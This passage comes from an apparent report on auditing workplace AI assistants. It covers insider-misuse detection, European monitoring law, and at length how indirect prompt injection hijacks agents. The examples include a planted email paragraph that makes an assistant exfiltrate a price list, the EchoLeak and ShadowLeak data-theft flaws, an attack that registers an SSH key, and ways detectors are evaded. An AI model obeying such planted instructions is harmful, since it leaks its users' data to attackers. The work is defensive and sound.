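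The researchers tested the system on three public datasets. Carnegie Mellon University created the two CERT datasets, which simulate 18 months of activity at an organisation. PicoDomain covers three days of activity on a small simulated network during an attack.

| Dataset | Employees and insiders | Malicious log entries | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
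| CERT r4.2 | 930 and 70 | 7,316 of 32.8 million | 0.961 | 95.8% | 3.7% |
| CERT r5.2 | 1,901 and 99 | 10,306 of 79.9 million | 0.959 | 95.6% | 3.9% |
| PicoDomain | 15 and 1 | 80 of 537,920 | 0.931 | 92.7% | 6.7% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it can be misleading when misuse is rare. In the full CERT r4.2 log, a detector that never flagged anything would judge about 99.98% of the entries correctly but catch nobody.

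The published scores come from a much more balanced test. Song and colleagues kept fewer than 20,000 harmless samples because some rival systems learn poorly when nearly all the data are harmless. The scores imply that between 39% and 43% of the test cases were malicious. If the same error rates applied to every entry in the full CERT r4.2 log, the system would raise about 1.2 million false alarms and 7,000 true ones, a precision of about 0.6%. This is a rough figure, since a firm would probably judge a person's whole day instead of each entry.

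The comparison with rival systems also needs caution. Accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that a system doesn't flag, so it must lie between them. Audit-LLM's scores meet this condition on all three datasets, but on CERT r4.2 the accuracy of five of the six rivals falls outside the range. LogGPT, for example, has a detection rate of 0.914 and left 0.816 of the harmless cases unflagged, yet its reported accuracy is 0.926. The paper may have averaged some scores differently, but it gives no formula.

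A comparison within the paper is more informative. On CERT r4.2, the same model had an accuracy of 0.662 with only a basic prompt and no agents, while the full system reached 0.961. Removing the debate between the two Executors lowered the full system's accuracy only to 0.946, so most of the gain came from dividing up the work and giving the model programs to run.

The simulated organisation in the CERT datasets has logs of logins, emails, web visits, file access and USB devices, but no AI assistant. The tests can suggest whether a language model can combine evidence from several ordinary logs, which Tarnbrook would need to do to follow files after they leave the assistant. They can't show what normal use of an assistant looks like, or whether a detector can tell a thief's request for contract terms from a colleague's. The share of malicious insiders is also unrealistically high. At the rate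 in CERT r5.2, a firm of Tarnbrook's size would have 99 of them.

Song and colleagues also ran the system for five days on 21 real Linux machines and planted four kinds of attack. It detected all four, but they were techniques such as password guessing and network sniffing, which are closer to outside intrusion than to misuse by an employee. The paper gives no count of false alarms for that trial. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo and would probably do better.

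Uber's detector is more relevant because it runs on real agent sessions. However, it most often found exposed credentials, so it has provided better evidence about careless disclosure than about theft.

### The case for and against reading prompts

In one of Audit-LLM's examples, the system correctly identifies an employee who installed software to record keystrokes. Part of its stated reason is that the employee's email "expresses dissatisfaction". Many honest people are unhappy at work, so a firm that treated complaints as evidence of theft would investigate many of them.

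Prompts can reveal more than emails. Employees might ask the assistant how to tell a manager about a cancer diagnosis, how a union calls a strike ballot, or for help drafting a complaint about a supervisor. A security analyst who reads those prompts learns things the employees never chose to tell the firm, and that the firm could use against them.

In its 2017 opinion on monitoring at work, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, warned that monitoring puts pressure on employees to conform to avoid being detected doing anything that might look like an anomaly. Peer comparison could easily have this effect, since it flags people who differ from their colleagues. The Working Party also said that monitoring can discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing by their superiors.

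The security argument for reading prompts is that they can clear someone. The contracts employee with 41 files looks suspicious from metadata alone, but if the prompt shows that the employee asked which contracts needed a new safety clause, the analyst can close the case without confronting anyone. Refusing to read any text can also leave other people unprotected, such as the colleague whose medical notes ended up in a public folder.

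This argument is convincing for particular conversations that a firm already has a reason to examine. It is much weaker as a reason for reading everybody's prompts, because nearly all of them come from people who have done nothing wrong. Automatic scanning doesn't remove this objection, since a false alarm from DLP software can lead someone to open a legitimate personal email, as the Article 29 Working Party notes.

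### What European law requires

The leading case is Bărbulescu v. Romania, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. An employee had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days, gave him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages, and dismissed him.

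The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and a smaller panel of the European court initially found the monitoring proportionate. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 11 votes to 6, holding that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They had not established whether the company warned him before the monitoring began, what specific reason justified it, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The company's ban on personal use was not enough to justify the monitoring, because an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

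The judgment does not forbid monitoring. It lists six factors that national courts should consider, and a firm can use them to check its own plans:

| Factor | What it would mean for Tarnbrook's assistant |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tell staff in advance that the firm logs their use and may open the text |
| Extent | Limit the people, dates and conversations, and the number of reviewers |
| Reasons | Have a stronger reason for reading text than for counting files |
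| Less intrusive methods | Try metadata first |
| Consequences | Use the results only for the stated purpose, and consider how severely they affect the employee |
| Safeguards | Make it impossible to open text without prior notice that this could happen |

The court's distinction between the flow of communications and their content closely matches the one between metadata and content records. But the Article 29 Working Party warns that analysing metadata can reveal as much about a person's life and habits as the content does. For example, a record that someone opened the sick-pay policy, the redundancy terms and the complaints procedure in one evening can reveal private concerns even without the content.

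The ruling was against Romania, and the court awarded the employee €1,365 in costs and no damages. The ruling affects private employers through their national courts, which have to weigh these factors in disputes about monitoring. The Convention also applies in the United Kingdom.

Data protection law adds further duties. The Article 29 Working Party considered consent "highly unlikely" to justify monitoring at work, because employees depend on their employer and can rarely refuse freely. A firm would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in protecting its data, and show that the monitoring is necessary, proportionate and as unintrusive as possible. Using information about health or union membership requires a further exception. The Working Party's opinion predates workplace chatbots and mainly interprets the law that applied before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)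 took effect in 2018, though it takes the new rules into account. The GDPR also lets countries add stricter rules for employment, so Tarnbrook would need local advice in each country where it has staff.

The opinion puts prevention ahead of detection. In its example, DLP software that checks outgoing email warns the sender before the message leaves and offers a chance to cancel it. For an AI assistant, a warning such as "this file has a medical label, and everyone can read this folder" would stop most careless disclosures without anyone having to read users' prompts. It would do little to stop the sales manager, who would learn what the software checks for.

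### Opening the text in stages

Security teams already review alerts in stages. As Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, describe it, junior analysts decide which alerts deserve attention and pass those to more experienced colleagues. For insider misuse, a firm can attach the employee's privacy to the same stages, so that most alerts end before anyone learns a name. At Tarnbrook, the review of the 41 files might go like this:

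1. A junior analyst sees the score, the file labels and the job group, with a code in place of the person's name.
2. If the score remains unexplained, a senior investigator learns the name and checks the person's role, leaving date and downloads.
3. If those checks increase the suspicion, the heads of security and personnel together approve opening the conversations that involved the 41 files, and no others.
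4. Before any disciplinary decision, the firm shows the employee the evidence and asks for an explanation.

If an account shows signs of being stolen, the team should lock it and telephone its owner at once, which doesn't require reading anything.

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has published rules of this kind for its staff and students. According to its help page *Copilot*, only operations and security staff in the IT department can reach the chat logs, and they have to activate their access in three steps. The system records each access, and nobody can delete the records. The university lists the purposes that justify access, such as security incidents and legal orders, and informs users before or after their logs are accessed.

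NTNU also rules out using chat logs to check up on people, to support decisions about individuals or to investigate cheating. A firm with the same rule could probably open the logs to contain a data leak, but it would struggle to use them to discipline the sales manager. If Tarnbrook wants to be able to use logs for discipline, it has to include that in its stated purposes and tell staff beforehand.

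The sales manager could delete the conversations while two department heads discuss whether to open them. To prevent this, Tarnbrook's system can copy the relevant conversations to a locked store when an alert reaches the second stage. Nobody can open the store without the approval in stage three, and if the investigator finds an innocent explanation, the firm deletes the copy unread.

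## How can logs show that an AI system followed an injected instruction?

To find an indirect prompt injection, an analyst looks for a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the assistant did next. The user's prompt is harmless because the instruction is in something else the assistant reads, unlike in employee misuse, where the request is in the prompt.

### A hijacked run, line by line

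Suppose a Tarnbrook buyer asks the assistant to summarise an email from Orrin Castings. An intruder in Orrin's mail system has added a paragraph in white type. Tarnbrook keeps full traces, and this one has seven entries:

| Entry | What the trace holds | What an analyst would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt: "Summarise the latest email from Orrin Castings" | The task needs one email |
| 2 | Tool call: search the mailbox for Orrin Castings. Result: one email | Expected |
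| 3 | Tool call: open the email. Result: three paragraphs about delivery dates, then one asking AI assistants to send the current price list to a certain address | Suspicious text in the input |
| 4 | Tool call: search shared files for "price list". Result: one file | An action the buyer never requested |
| 5 | Tool call: open the price list. Result: 640 prices | Data the task did not need |
| 6 | Tool call: email the prices to the address in entry 3. Result: sent | A new recipient, and confidential data in the output |
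| 7 | Response: a four-line summary of the delivery dates | Nothing unusual |

The buyer sees only entry 7. Most of the signs could be innocent by themselves, since an article about prompt injection can contain suspicious text and a new supplier is a new recipient. The strongest evidence is that the address in entry 6 appears in the email but nowhere earlier in the run, and Tarnbrook has never written to it.

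Entry 3 alone would show only an attempt, because models often ignore planted instructions. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark, agents do office tasks in simulated workplaces while reading planted instructions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) analysed recorded AgentDojo runs, including 2,294 attacks that achieved the attacker's goal and 4,987 that did not. One older model accounts for 81% of the successes.

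A metadata record of the buyer's run would still show the sequence of tool calls (search, open, search, open, send) and probably the name of the price list. It would not show the recipient, because a metadata record leaves out the tool call's arguments. Tarnbrook could find the recipient in the mail server's log by matching the time and the assistant's service account.

### Searching the text that the assistant read

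The simplest method searches tool results for phrases that address an AI system or tell it to disregard its instructions. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs. The phrases separate the two this well only because the benchmark builds its attacks from a few templates. They also appear in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so a match doesn't show whether the AI system followed the injected instruction.

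A trained classifier can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance. Liu tested 15 classifiers with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, and Horizon-Labs performed best on agent data. It detected 82% of injected tool results in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents. Its training data included instructions planted inside documents and tool results.

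The form of the training data seems to matter more than which attacks it includes. The training data for another classifier, PIGuard, included 53 of the 62 attacks in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the injected results that used those 53 attacks and 56% of the results that used the new ones.

The log should also record the type of each piece of text. The Sheltron classifier, for example, accepts a label for where its input came from. It flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench tool results when they were labeled "other", and 4% when they were correctly labeled as tool results.

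Both methods need a content record with the uncut text of what each tool returned.

### Comparing each action with the request

An analyst could also ignore the email and check whether each action serves the buyer's request. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, automates this. For each step, it prompts a language model with the request and the earlier steps to check whether the new step serves some other purpose. In the buyer's run, it should raise an alert at entry 4, when the assistant searches for the price list.

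This method needs the prompt, the tool names and the arguments, but not the tool results. A firm could therefore use it without storing the full text of every document the assistant opens. Attackers also have less opportunity to influence the monitor, because it never reads the planted text directly.

The monitor works less well when the request is vague, because "Deal with Orrin's email" could justify almost anything the email asks for. It also relies on the meaning of tool names. Abbasi and colleagues measured how well detectors rank hijacked runs above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AlignmentCheck's score fell from 0.86 to 0.77 when they hid the tool names, so a firm that gives its tools names like "function_12" makes detection harder.

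### Comparing the run with earlier ones

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, compare each run with past runs instead of with the request. Their system uses logs from a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. It does not need the prompt or the model's reasoning, and it works in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels according to the order in which earlier harmless runs called them, and cuts those runs into short sequences.
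2. A language model summarises the circumstances in which each sequence normally occurs. In a clinic, for example, a sequence that ends with a referral to orthopaedics might normally follow a complaint of knee or arm pain.
3. For a new run, the system checks whether each sequence has occurred before. If it has, the system checks whether the circumstances fit.

At Tarnbrook, the assistant has probably never opened the price list and sent an email while summarising a message, so the check on sequences would flag the run. If the assistant also prepares quotations, the same calls are routine, and only the check on circumstances would flag the run, because no customer had asked for a quotation. The check on sequences can work from metadata, but the check on circumstances needs the tool calls' arguments and results.

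Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that refers patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. Each had 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs called tools in an order that had not occurred before. The other half used a familiar order but had something wrong in the content, such as a patient with foot pain being referred to the ear, nose and throat department. Some of the abnormal runs came from unusual user requests, so the results don't measure only prompt injection.

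With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Judging by the published scores, it also flagged about 3% of harmless clinic runs and 7% of harmless purchasing runs. With the smaller Gemma 3 model, it flagged about a third of harmless clinic runs. In a trial at a technology company, whose own testers attacked a working agent, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted disturbances (94%). The trial had no reported false positive rate.

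TraceAegis had a much higher false positive rate on AgentDojo, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, found that it interfered with 34% to 36% of harmless tasks. They suggest that harmless tasks also take uncommon routes, which are hard for such a system to distinguish from attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a firm has to prepare more whenever it gives the assistant a new kind of task.

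New tools can also cause false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the tool sequences in *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. With familiar tools, the network flagged 4.5% of harmless runs. When the researchers hid every tool's name to make all the tools look new, it flagged 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. Without such training, connecting the assistant to a new system could produce many false alarms.

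### Why the origin of a text does not settle the matter

Flagging every action that depends on text from outside the firm would not separate harmless content from injected content because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both can arrive through the same authorised tool. In entry 3, the approved mail tool returned the delivery dates and the planted paragraph together, with one sender and one time, so the log shows the same origin for both. If Tarnbrook distrusted the whole email, the buyer would get no summary, but trusting it because the tool is approved would let the price list leave the firm.

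The action can be just as ambiguous. In this run, sending a document to an address given in an email is theft, but it would be correct if the buyer had asked the assistant to send Orrin whatever it needed. An analyst can't tell from the source of the address alone whether the buyer authorised its use.

In tests on AgentDojo, ProvSEEK, a system that reconstructs where evidence came from, interfered with 51% to 56% of harmless tasks and let 14% to 18% of attacks succeed. Its designers built it to investigate threats, so controlling an agent is a harder test than it was meant for.

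AgentSentry instead tests whether the agent would still propose the action without the planted instruction. Before the agent acts, the system saves its state and repeats the step several times without carrying anything out:

1. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question that asks whether the content tries to direct the agent. The answer identifies the suspect passages and the action they would cause.
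2. It removes those passages and asks the same question again, to confirm that they caused that action.
3. It repeats the step with the user's own request and the cleaned content, and compares the agent's proposal with the original one.

In the buyer's run, the agent would search for the price list when the email contained the injected paragraph and write the summary when it didn't, which is good evidence that the paragraph caused the search. AgentSentry then lets the agent continue with the cleaned email, so the buyer still gets the summary.

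AgentSentry can't run this test from a stored trace, because it needs the agent's exact state at that moment and the ability to call the model again. Tarnbrook could save the findings in its audit log, which would give investigators evidence of cause that ordinary traces lack.

Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attacks against agents built on each of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, between 26% and 39% of attacks succeeded, averaged over three kinds of attack. With AgentSentry in place, none succeeded, though it interfered with between two and five of 97 harmless tasks. No successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% for each model, and all three models are well behind current ones.

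Its results were weaker in longer runs, where the planted text took effect many steps later. In these runs, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the system interfered with 9 of 96 harmless runs. It also increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds.

AgentSentry looks for planted instructions but does not check whether planted information is true. If an email falsely gives a new address for Orrin's accounts department, there is no instruction to remove, so the agent would propose the same action each time. A firm would have to check the address against its own supplier records.

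### How the detectors compare

The table lists the main published results. The false positive rates come from different kinds of harmless data, so the table does not rank the detectors.

| Detector | Records it needs | Test | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs classifier | Text of tool results | AgentDojo tool results | 82% | 1%, set by the tester |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Prompt, tool names, arguments | AgentDojo runs | 90% | 17% |
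| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Prompt, tool names, arguments | AgentDojo runs | 88% | 4% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Order of calls, arguments, tool results | Its own clinic runs | 96% | About 3% |
| Network trained on tool sequences | Tool names, order, sizes of results | AgentDrift runs | 68% | 4.5% |
| AgentSentry | Live state of the agent | 120 attacked and 60 harmless workflows on OpenClaw, an agent platform | 94% | 3% |

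When attacks are rare, even a 4% false positive rate makes most alerts false. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of runs were hijacked, 32% of AlignmentCheck's alerts with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be real. At Tarnbrook's assumed rate of one in 10,000, about 0.2% would be real. On AgentDrift's runs, the same monitor flagged 31% of harmless cases, many of which the benchmark's designers had made to resemble attacks.

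Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one benchmark works on another. Every detector they trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. One was their reconstruction of *DriftNet* (2026), a design whose developers report accurate detection on AgentDrift. The reconstruction scored 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.48 on AgentDojo, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The detectors had probably learned to recognize traces of how the data were made instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training runs but in only 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, which the researchers did not train on either benchmark, scored 0.93 on AgentDojo. That score may be slightly too high, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's wording on AgentDojo.

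Tarnbrook's own tests with planted attacks are therefore a better guide than a published score. The tests should include harmless emails that look suspicious, because these produce more false alarms than ordinary ones. One of the simpler detectors flagged 12% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless runs and 39% of its harmless runs that looked like attacks.

### EchoLeak: which logs could have shown it?

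EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with the official number CVE-2025-32711, that let an outsider steal data by sending an email. The research group Aim Labs found it, and its head described the attack in a primary account (Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). It ran as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email whose instructions seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag it.
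2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put sensitive data into a web address in its answer. Its filter for outside links did not recognise the format.
4. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, as it would an image. The request went through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security rules allowed, and the service passed it to the attacker's server.

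The employee did not have to click anything. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, so the answer gave no sign of where the link had come from. These steps suggest what each log could have shown:

| Log | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| Incoming mail | A long email from an outside sender, with nothing obviously malicious |
| Copilot audit record | The outside email among the resources, beside internal files; no injection flag, because the classifier missed it |
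| Stored text of the answer | A web address containing confidential data |
| Web proxy | A request to a Microsoft Teams address; the final destination and the data only if the proxy decrypts traffic and records full addresses |

The text of the answer would have been the best evidence, if the stored copy kept the hidden link. A search for unfamiliar domains might still have missed the link, because its outermost address belonged to Microsoft. A better rule would look for unusually long web addresses, or for one address inside another. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends logging prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, and checking answers for long, random-looking strings that may be encoded data.

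Metadata could also have helped reveal the attack. Ravia's team wrote the email to cover many common topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. The audit log would then show one outside email beside unrelated requests. A weekly search for outside messages that Copilot had opened for many different questions might have found the email, along with many harmless ones such as popular newsletters.

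Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. A firm that kept Copilot audit records for the default 180 days could have searched back to mid-December 2024 on the day of the announcement. A firm that kept them for only 30 days would have had records from only the last few weeks before the fix.

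Another case from 2025 involved ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail account and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature send inbox data to an attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so the data could leave without any trace in the user's browser or on the firm's computers. Only the provider's records, and not the firm's own network logs, could have shown the request. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real users.

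### What a trace can miss

Some injections change only the agent's answer, so a detector that checks only tool calls would miss them. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked an agent to compare the cost of top-rated hotels in Paris and London. An attacker had planted an instruction in the hotel reviews to recommend a different hotel. Zhang and colleagues found that the undefended agent made the expected tool calls and chose the right hotels, but began its answer with the attacker's recommendation.

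A model that compares the answer with the prompt could detect a recommendation that nobody asked for, but it would have more trouble detecting an omission. If an instruction planted in a document makes the assistant leave a price increase out of a summary, the summary contains nothing suspicious, so the model also has to compare it with the original document. Tarnbrook could run this check on a sample of answers about contracts and prices.

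Detectors can also miss injected instructions that resemble ordinary business text, as EchoLeak showed. Suppliers, for example, often ask customers to forward a form or use a new contact. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 93% of planted requests for a harmless but unrelated task, while the next best detector caught 39%, but PIGuard had trained on data from the same benchmark. Comparing the AI system's actions with the user's request may work better because it does not depend on suspicious wording.

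A log may also be missing the injected instruction. If the planted text is in an image, such as a scanned letter, a log that stores only text will record the file's name but not the wording. Some characters are invisible on screen but readable by a model, and software that cleans up text before storing it may delete them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which data was hidden in such characters inside a link and left the firm when the user clicked it. Tarnbrook can reduce this risk by keeping the original file with the extracted text and counting invisible characters before any software removes them.

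Attackers can also adapt to a detector they know. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing one cue the attacker controls cut a trained detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%.

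## How can investigators trace an injected instruction back to its source?

Suppose a customer tells Tarnbrook that a competitor has its price list. An analyst searches the mail server's log and finds that the assistant sent the prices to an unfamiliar address. Using the time of the message and the assistant's service account, the analyst identifies a single run in the assistant's log. The analyst then has to find out why the assistant sent the prices.

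Working backwards like this is much easier than searching all traffic. The detector in the earlier worked example catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Across 100,000 interactions a day, only about 0.9% of its alerts were real. Suppose the suspect run read 20 texts, one of which contained a planted instruction. The same detector would flag that text 90% of the time and, on average, 0.19 of the other 19, so about 83% of its flags would be correct. The share is higher because the analyst has excluded 99,999 interactions unrelated to the theft.

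This calculation assumes that an injection caused the email. The buyer might have asked for it, or the assistant might have made a mistake, so the investigation has to be able to end without blaming an injection. If there was one, a complete answer has these parts:

| Part of the answer | In Tarnbrook's run | What the firm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The email from Orrin Castings with the planted paragraph | Removes it and warns Orrin |
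| Point of entry | The log line where the assistant opened that email | Learns when and through which tool the text got in |
| Actions that followed | Finding, opening and sending the price list | Undoes or contains each one |

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins often use a provenance graph, a diagram that links each event to the events and files that caused it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes following such a graph backwards from the point of detection to the root cause, and forwards to later effects. Investigating an injection also requires tracing in both directions, but the links are harder to find in an agent's log.

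### An attack with steps that share no data

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a longer attack than Tarnbrook's. A user asks an agent to download a software release from a web page and upload it to a repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The release page contains a planted instruction. While the agent carries on with the upload, it also makes four calls that the user never requested:

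1. It registers the attacker's SSH key, a credential that lets its holder connect to the account without a password.
2. It reads the received emails, presumably to find a confirmation message.
3. It verifies the GitHub account.
4. It clears its own working memory.

The log mixes requested and unrequested calls. If an alert flags only the cleared memory, the incident could look like a minor fault. But the attacker can use the key until someone revokes it, so investigators who look only at the memory will miss the most dangerous step.

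### Following the data

One approach links two calls when data from the first appears in the second. It works in Tarnbrook's run because the address in the outgoing message first appeared in Orrin's email. It fails on the release page because the calls that read the received emails and clear the memory take no parameters, so they contain no address or file name to match with an earlier result.

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also infers which earlier prompts and tool results each action depended on, so it can link steps without matching data. This finds more of the attack but also includes harmless calls. When Yao and colleagues tested AgentArmor on 100 attacks, it recovered 94% of the malicious calls, but only 54% of the calls in its reconstructed chains were malicious. For a typical attack of four calls, the analyst would get a list of about seven.

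A link to a whole document may also be too coarse. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. A note hidden in the bill tells the agent to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the bill, so the origin alone doesn't distinguish the real payment from the theft, as with Orrin's email.

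ARGUS divides each text into passages, labels each passage as benign or anomalous, and traces an action's arguments to the passages that support them. It is a defence that runs before an action, not an investigator's tool. It cut the success rate of 320 attacks, which the researchers wrote to fit the surrounding task, from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of tasks without an attack.

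### Scoring the text that influenced the output

Another approach scores how much each piece of input contributed to the model's output. Language models compute *attention weights*, numbers that determine how strongly each earlier word affects the processing of the next one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages the highest weights in each passage and ranks the passages by that average. In one test, an attacker planted five passages for each question in a collection, and the model read 50 passages retrieved from it. On average, 95% of the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest were planted, compared with 80% for an earlier method, TracLLM. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, and TracLLM took more than 100.

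An injected instruction is harder to trace when it is repeated. The attention weights for one output word add up to 1. If the model represents *m* planted words identically, they receive equal weights, so none can receive more than 1/*m*. Each of ten copies of an instruction could therefore score well below a single copy on its own. AttnTrace compensates by scoring many random subsets of the passages, most of which contain fewer copies.

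A firm that uses a commercial model can't see the model's attention weights. The researchers suggest running the same text through an open model instead, which assumes that both models respond to the planted text in the same way. Scoring also explains only one output at a time. It might connect the cleared memory to the release page, but it would not reveal the registered key.

### Removing the text to see what changes

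The remaining approach is to remove a piece of input and see whether the action still occurs, as AgentSentry does on a running agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) applies this approach to stored logs with a system called NeuroTaint. For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for the suspect text in the action's arguments, either word for word or reworded. If it finds nothing, it replaces the suspect text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". Without rerunning the agent, a language model then predicts whether it would still have acted.

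In 400 test scenarios, 200 of which contained a real influence, NeuroTaint found 187 of those influences and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or had stored and reused later. Many of the false alarms occurred when an action concerned the same topic as the suspect text but did not come from it.

The method is weaker at identifying the source of an attack, because an action usually has several necessary causes. If the analyst removed the result of the mailbox search, the assistant would never open Orrin's email and the price list would stay where it was, but the search itself was harmless. In Yao and colleagues' test, NeuroTaint detected 98 of 100 attacks but located the point of entry in only 40. Removing one text at a time can also miss a real cause, because if two emails contain the same planted instruction, removing either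 one changes nothing.

An analyst could rerun the agent instead of asking for a prediction. But *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, points out that identical inputs need not produce identical traces. Suppose the assistant obeys the planted paragraph in three runs out of ten. If the analyst deletes the paragraph, repeats the run once and sees no theft, that proves little, because seven out of ten runs with the paragraph in place would also be harmless. The analyst would need many runs both with and without the paragraph, and the vendor may have replaced the model since the incident.

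*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from events that merely influence it. The mailbox search, Orrin's email and the price list all influenced the theft, so even a perfect measure of influence would not show which of them was at fault. To decide that, an investigator also has to know what the buyer authorised.

### How AgentTracer works

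AgentTracer combines the links between actions with a description of what the user authorised. It needs one known bad action and a log of the user's requests and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It then works in five steps.

1. **Cut out the relevant part of the log.** The system searches for tool calls that match the bad action and its target. It keeps the records from the closest earlier user request up to that action. If several calls match, it examines the newest first.
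2. **Build a graph of decisions.** A language model reads the agent's reasoning and notes what each decision was based on, what the agent meant to do and what it expected to obtain. The system matches these notes to successful tool calls. If the reasoning before the key registration refers to the release page, the graph gets an arrow from the page to the key, even though the two calls share no data.
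3. **Work out what the user authorised.** Requests leave a lot unsaid, so the system fills them in from a prepared knowledge base about 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. The entry for sending a file, for example, allows the agent to find and read the file first.
4. **Mark departures.** The system checks the action, its target and any constraints on it, and marks a call that fails any of these checks for every authorised step.
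5. **Trace back.** Starting from the bad action, the system follows marked arrows until it finds no earlier one. If the trail ends at outside content, it reports that content as the source, the log line that brought it in as the point of entry, and the calls along the trail as the attack.

One of the paper's examples shows how the checks in step 4 differ. A user asks an agent to summarise a payroll file and send only the summary to an external auditor if the total exceeds $1 million. Deleting the file would be an unauthorised action. Sending the summary to someone else would be the wrong target. Sending it to the auditor when the total is $900,000 would break a constraint.

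Some requests leave some details to a document. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, AgentTracer lets the file supply only the payee and the amount. The hidden service charge in the electricity bill should therefore count as a departure. A false account number in the normal place on the bill probably would not, because the user authorised the agent to take the payee from the file.

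If the trail ends somewhere other than outside content, AgentTracer doesn't classify the case as an injection, since the agent may have misunderstood the request or made an error.

### Results on 600 attacks

Yao and colleagues took 300 logs of successful attacks from each of the AgentDyn and InjecAgent datasets. The attacks involved tasks such as online shopping, finance and code hosting, and averaged about three malicious calls each. They mixed these logs with five months of ordinary activity, made up of 1,800 harmless requests and 9,000 tool calls. They then gave AgentTracer the bad action in each attack and compared its answer with their own annotations.

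| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.67% | 96.00% | 97.34% |
| Point of entry located exactly | 93.33% | 95.00% | 94.17% |
| Malicious calls recovered | 89.24% | 91.25% | 90.25% |
| Recovered calls that were malicious (path precision) | 91.11% | 96.00% | 93.56% |

AgentTracer found the right log line in 565 of the 600 attacks but missed about a tenth of the malicious calls. An analyst should also read the rest of the run, because if the missed call were the key registration, the firm would close the case while the attacker still had access.

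The harmless activity added less difficulty to the test than its volume suggests, because the first step discards nearly all of it. When the researchers removed this filtering and had a language model examine the whole history, accuracy on a separate sample of 100 attacks fell only from 91% to 89%. The main benefit of filtering was efficiency, since analysis without it took 31% longer and used 51% more text.

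The researchers compared AgentTracer with seven other systems on another 100 attacks, which averaged four malicious calls each. Two of the seven, Codex and OpenClaw, are general-purpose agents that simply received the log and the task. Agent-BOM is also based on a dependency graph, and AuthGraph compares what an agent did with what the user authorised.

| System | Points of entry located | Malicious calls recovered | Path precision |
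|---|---|---|---|
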